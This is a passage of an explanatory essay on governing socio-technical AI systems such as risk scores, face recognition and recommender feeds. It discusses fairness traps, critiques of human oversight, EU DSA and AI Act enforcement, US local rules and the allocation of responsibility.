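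The formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a word like "fairness". Journalists at ProPublica objected that COMPAS, a score used in American criminal courts, had different error rates for different racial groups. Its maker replied that it was equally accurate for each. Both statements can be true, as these invented figures show:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
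| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the software labels high risk | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| People who do not reoffend but get the label | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A high-risk label is right 80% of the time in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to get one if they are in group A. We can show this conflict mathematically, but we can't use mathematics to decide which measure matters more. Selbst and colleagues suggest that this depends on the setting. If an employer's screening software wrongly accepts a candidate, the interview can correct the mistake, but a wrong high-risk label in a criminal court can keep someone in jail.

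The ripple effect trap means overlooking how a new tool changes the people already in the system. A judge might defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as interference by a private company. At sentencing, a score for dangerousness could also lead judges to care more about keeping offenders locked up and less about rehabilitation, which has no score. Physical equipment can have similar effects. When two otherwise identical hospitals bought CT scanners, the machines became part of an existing struggle between radiologists and technicians over who could interpret the results.

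Finally, the solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must involve technology. Selbst and colleagues ask whether missing a court date is partly a sign of poverty. If so, paying defendants' bus fares might do more good than predicting who will not turn up.

These are examples and arguments, so they do not show how often designers make each mistake. A designer who avoids the traps by modelling the judges of one court gets a better picture of that court, but the software is harder to use elsewhere. Selbst and colleagues accept this trade-off.

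### Four points of intervention

People who want to correct a system can change its objective or data, its interface, the organisation's procedures, or the law. The evidence for these interventions differs in quality and kind.

| What changes | Example | Evidence that it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective or data | Demoting hostile posts | Randomised trials on live feeds, but only simulations for crime records | Small effects so far, and the operator has to agree |
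| Interface and user choice | A setting for a chronological feed | Experiments with mixed results | Users may not change the setting, or may do so too late |
| Procedures | Requiring independent evidence before an arrest | Field comparisons and case studies | Staff may ignore the rule |
| Law | Fining a company that does not assess its risks | Early cases, with little measurement of outcomes | Slow, and companies can contest it |

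Changes to the objective can go well beyond demoting posts. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, proposes writing social limits into the training of a model. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts the model's settings θ to reduce its error L at the main task. Basir adds measures of harm, written cᵢ, so that each step becomes

θ ← θ − η(∇L + λ Σ∇cᵢ)

The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, η is the step size, and λ sets how much the harms count. For software that decides which patients need urgent care, one harm might be that it misses serious cases more often in some groups than in others. Basir would also send uncertain cases to a person, monitor the system in use, and return to an earlier version if the difference between groups exceeded a set limit.

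Describing this design does not show that it works. Somebody still has to choose λ and the limit, and that choice is open to the formalism trap.

One promising intervention at the interface is to change how much the software leaves its user to decide. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes programs that produce a set of possible answers with a guaranteed minimum probability of including the right one. If the set has only one answer, the program decides. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, and on some tasks this made decisions more accurate. The method is hard to apply to face searches, because the culprit may not be in the database and a list of candidates therefore has no such guarantee.

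Another proposal is to warn users when a result is unreliable. According to Kudina and van de Poel, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp developed the idea in response to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax agency's software wrongly put many citizens in high-risk categories. The software could, for instance, warn an official that it cannot give an accurate answer in a particular case. This gives the official a specific reason to doubt that result, which should be more useful than general advice to be careful.

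The evidence for giving users a choice is weaker. On X, switching off the algorithmic feed did not reverse the shift in opinion that followed switching it on. The option to switch it off may still be worth offering to people who want it, whatever its effect on politics.

The Durham coal faces are some of the better evidence for changing procedures, because the procedures there changed while the machinery stayed the same. But people don't always follow written rules. The Washington Post found that police had made arrests after facial recognition searches without corroborating evidence, and most of these arrests broke the departments' own rules. Such a rule would be much harder to ignore if a prosecutor refused every warrant application that lacked independent evidence.

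The law usually works through the other three points, by making an operator change its ranking, settings or procedures. It can therefore succeed only if at least one of those changes would help.

### Human review

The most common change to procedure is to have a person check what the software produces. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that this is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on it and argued that it can make matters worse:

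1. The policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that people oversee them.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot reliably find and correct an algorithm's errors.
3. The condition therefore does not remove the risk.
4. It does, however, make the algorithm look acceptable, and it provides someone to blame when things go wrong.

As an example of blame, Green cites a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a face recognition search. Officials attributed the arrest to poor police work, not to the decision to use the software.

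Green's experiments with Yiling Chen support the second premise. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they gave participants the files of defendants awaiting trial, some with a risk score and some without. The scores did not make decisions more accurate, and in some conditions they widened the racial disparity. Judges might respond differently, but the face-matching studies found similar problems among trained staff.

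Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, because people have sometimes caught automated systems' errors. They argue that an overseer is effective if four conditions hold. She must be able to change what happens, know enough about the risk, be able to carry out her decision, and want to reduce the risk. An officer reviewing a candidate list clearly meets the first condition, since she can drop the match. She may well fail the second, because she sees only lookalikes and rarely learns whether her past choices were right. Fatigue after reviewing a hundred faces could make her fail the third. The fourth is uncertain too, because she wants to close the case as well as avoid arresting an innocent person.

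Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts most of Green's evidence and suggests designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. He distinguishes people who can affect a decision as it is made, such as this officer, from those who correct decisions afterwards, such as an auditor. Both may lack competence or have bad incentives. Laux takes six principles from democratic government: justification, mandates that expire, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability before courts, and transparency. A police force could apply some of them by having two examiners judge a match independently and renewing its permission to use the software only if an outside audit goes well.

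A third response depends on the kind of AI. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) uses lessons from policing to argue that human review can work for narrow tools, because the reviewer only has to judge whether a result makes sense in a wider context. General-purpose AI, such as a language model that analyses a case file, takes over the reviewer's reasoning. Checking it properly would require the time and expertise it was supposed to save, so the paper calls human review of such AI incoherent. That goes a little too far, because a supervisor who thoroughly checked one analysis in ten would keep most of the savings and could still discover that the software was unreliable, though she would miss many individual errors. People also review some narrow tools badly, including face recognition.

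The replies narrow Green's second premise but do not refute it. They describe conditions under which oversight could work, but ordinary police practice often fails to meet them. His fourth step is harder to test, because nobody knows how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if they could not have promised human review.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and then obtain democratic approval before adopting the algorithm. He does not propose removing the reviewer.

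### European law on feeds

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including those created by their recommenders. Examples are the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, minors or public health. The platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, which is the automated analysis of personal data to predict, for example, a person's interests or behaviour.

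The duty to assess risks suits a socio-technical system because a company cannot fulfil it by testing its model in isolation. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, has begun to reject assessments that it considers too general. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a €200 million fine for the shopping site Temu. Temu's assessment relied on general information about online shopping and did not examine whether the site's own recommender promoted illegal products.

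The Commission has also turned to the design of feeds. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Commission objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram. On 6 November it announced, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, that TikTok's feed could lead users into "rabbit holes". The objection is to a feedback loop rather than to any single video, because the more a user interacts with videos about sadness or body image, for example, the more of them the feed recommends.

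The Commission's findings about Meta's and TikTok's feeds are preliminary, and the companies can reply before it decides whether they broke the law. Neither case yet provides evidence that a redesigned feed improves anyone's health.

Enforcement has produced some smaller changes sooner. In November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's commitments to make it easier to report illegal posts and challenge moderation decisions (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice of a feed without profiling. The apps had been switching users back to the personalised feed whenever they reopened them, which meets the wording of a rule requiring that choice much better than its purpose. Meta said it would appeal.

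### European law on police AI

The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since 2 February 2025. One ban covers software that predicts whether a particular person will commit a crime, if the prediction relies solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. It does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

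Software that predicts where crime will happen generally falls outside the ban, so police in the EU could still use a system like PredPol. The Los Angeles points list would be a harder case, because a police force might argue that a score based partly on criminal records does not rely "solely" on profiling.

The Act also bans police from using real-time biometric identification, such as live face recognition, in public places, with three exceptions:

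- searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding someone suspected of a serious crime on the Act's list, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

Even then, national law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it beforehand. In an emergency, police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours. A company that breaks the Act's bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether to fine its public authorities and how much.

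The Act treats searches of recorded images as "high-risk" rather than banning them. It will generally require two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although national law can waive this for the police. The experiments on labelled faces support keeping the two checks separate. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

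In March 2025 Hungary let police use face recognition to identify people who attended prohibited Pride events. Attending is a minor offence, far less serious than the crimes listed in the EU AI Act, but police who searched photographs after a march could argue that the Act's ban on real-time identification did not apply because the images were recorded.

The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight, and their developers must help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that this puts too much of the duty on developers, because how an organisation sets up the work also contributes to the bias. For example, a developer can add an on-screen warning, but the police force using the system decides how long an officer has to check its output.

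### American state and city rules

In the United States, states and cities set many of the rules on these technologies. Under a 2020 Washington State law, one of the more detailed, agencies must test face recognition software in the conditions in which staff will use it before using it for decisions with legal effects. Trained reviewers must have the authority to change those decisions, and police may not treat a match as their only basis for probable cause. *Osorio v. Kilmer* suggests a similar limit under the Constitution, though the court ruled at an early stage of the case.

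San Francisco banned its agencies from using face recognition in 2019, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020. Such bans are easy to understand, but they cover only the city's own agencies. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which also had a ban, had asked police in neighbouring towns to run face searches for them. Shared licence plate cameras create a similar problem.

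Rules on feeds mostly concern children. In 2024, California and New York passed laws that restrict personalised "addictive" feeds for minors unless a parent consents. Companies challenged California's law on free speech grounds, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand.

### Testing the whole system

Washington's requirement to test software in realistic conditions is unusual, and it would be more useful if the tests included the people who act on the results. In an invented example, a face recognition program puts the culprit on the candidate list in 95% of searches, and officers pick him 70% of the time when he is listed. They therefore find him in 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% of searches. The police then buy a better program that lists him 99% of the time, but the lookalikes it lists are more convincing, so officers pick him only 66% of the time when he is listed. They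 now find him in 0.99 × 0.66 = 65.3% of searches, slightly less often than with the old program.

A police force could measure this by mixing searches with known answers into examiners' ordinary work, including some where the culprit is not in the database. It would record how often examiners found the right person, named an innocent one, or asked for other evidence. It could also randomly assign examiners to different procedures to compare current practice with a shorter list or an independent second opinion. Examiners should know that such tests happen but not which searches they are, and a supervisor would have to stop each test before it led to an arrest.

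*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies a similar standard to oversight in general, calling it effective if it makes harm less frequent and less severe, including harm that the overseers introduce. By that standard, counting how often staff overrule the software is not enough to show that oversight works, because they may be overruling correct results.

Feeds are harder to test because the operator controls both the software and the records. Since October 2025, the DSA has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. These data may fill some gaps in outside researchers' records, but they cannot replace an experiment.

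### Who is responsible

Including more people and organisations in a system may spread responsibility so widely that nobody holds it. After a wrongful arrest, the supplier may truthfully say that it sold only a tool for generating leads, the detective that a witness confirmed the match, and the judge that the warrant application looked sound.

Chen and Metcalf argue that because a socio-technical view counts what happens after a sale as part of the system, developers can no longer claim that their responsibility ends at the sale, and regulators have more than the code to regulate. But they concede that some technologists have used the term "socio-technical" to dismiss difficult social problems as somebody else's job. Adopting the view is evidently not enough to settle who is responsible.

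One answer is that several people can each be fully responsible for different failures. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible if she could affect the outcome, knew enough about the situation and had control over her own actions. On this view, the detectives in the St. Louis case were responsible for steering an injured witness towards Gatlin's photograph. The department was responsible for making sure officers followed its rule against relying on a match alone. The supplier would share responsibility if it knew its program performed badly on blurry, masked faces and did not warn the police.

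It also helps not to draw the system's boundary too widely. Selbst and colleagues admit that nobody can design for a whole society and recommend including at least one technical and one social element. A police force could start with the search program and the officers who use it, then add the prosecutor if warrants are the problem. Each addition should come with a duty and a named person with the power to carry it out.

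Responsibility is harder to assign when an operator does not know what its recommender has learned from last week's clicks, because on this account a person who could not have known is not responsible. The law can create a duty to find out, as the DSA does by requiring annual assessments. On 3 December 2026, the Commission objected to Meta's handling of scam advertisements, which had appeared billions of times in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The risk had remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments, so Meta could hardly claim ignorance. If the Commission confirms its finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue.
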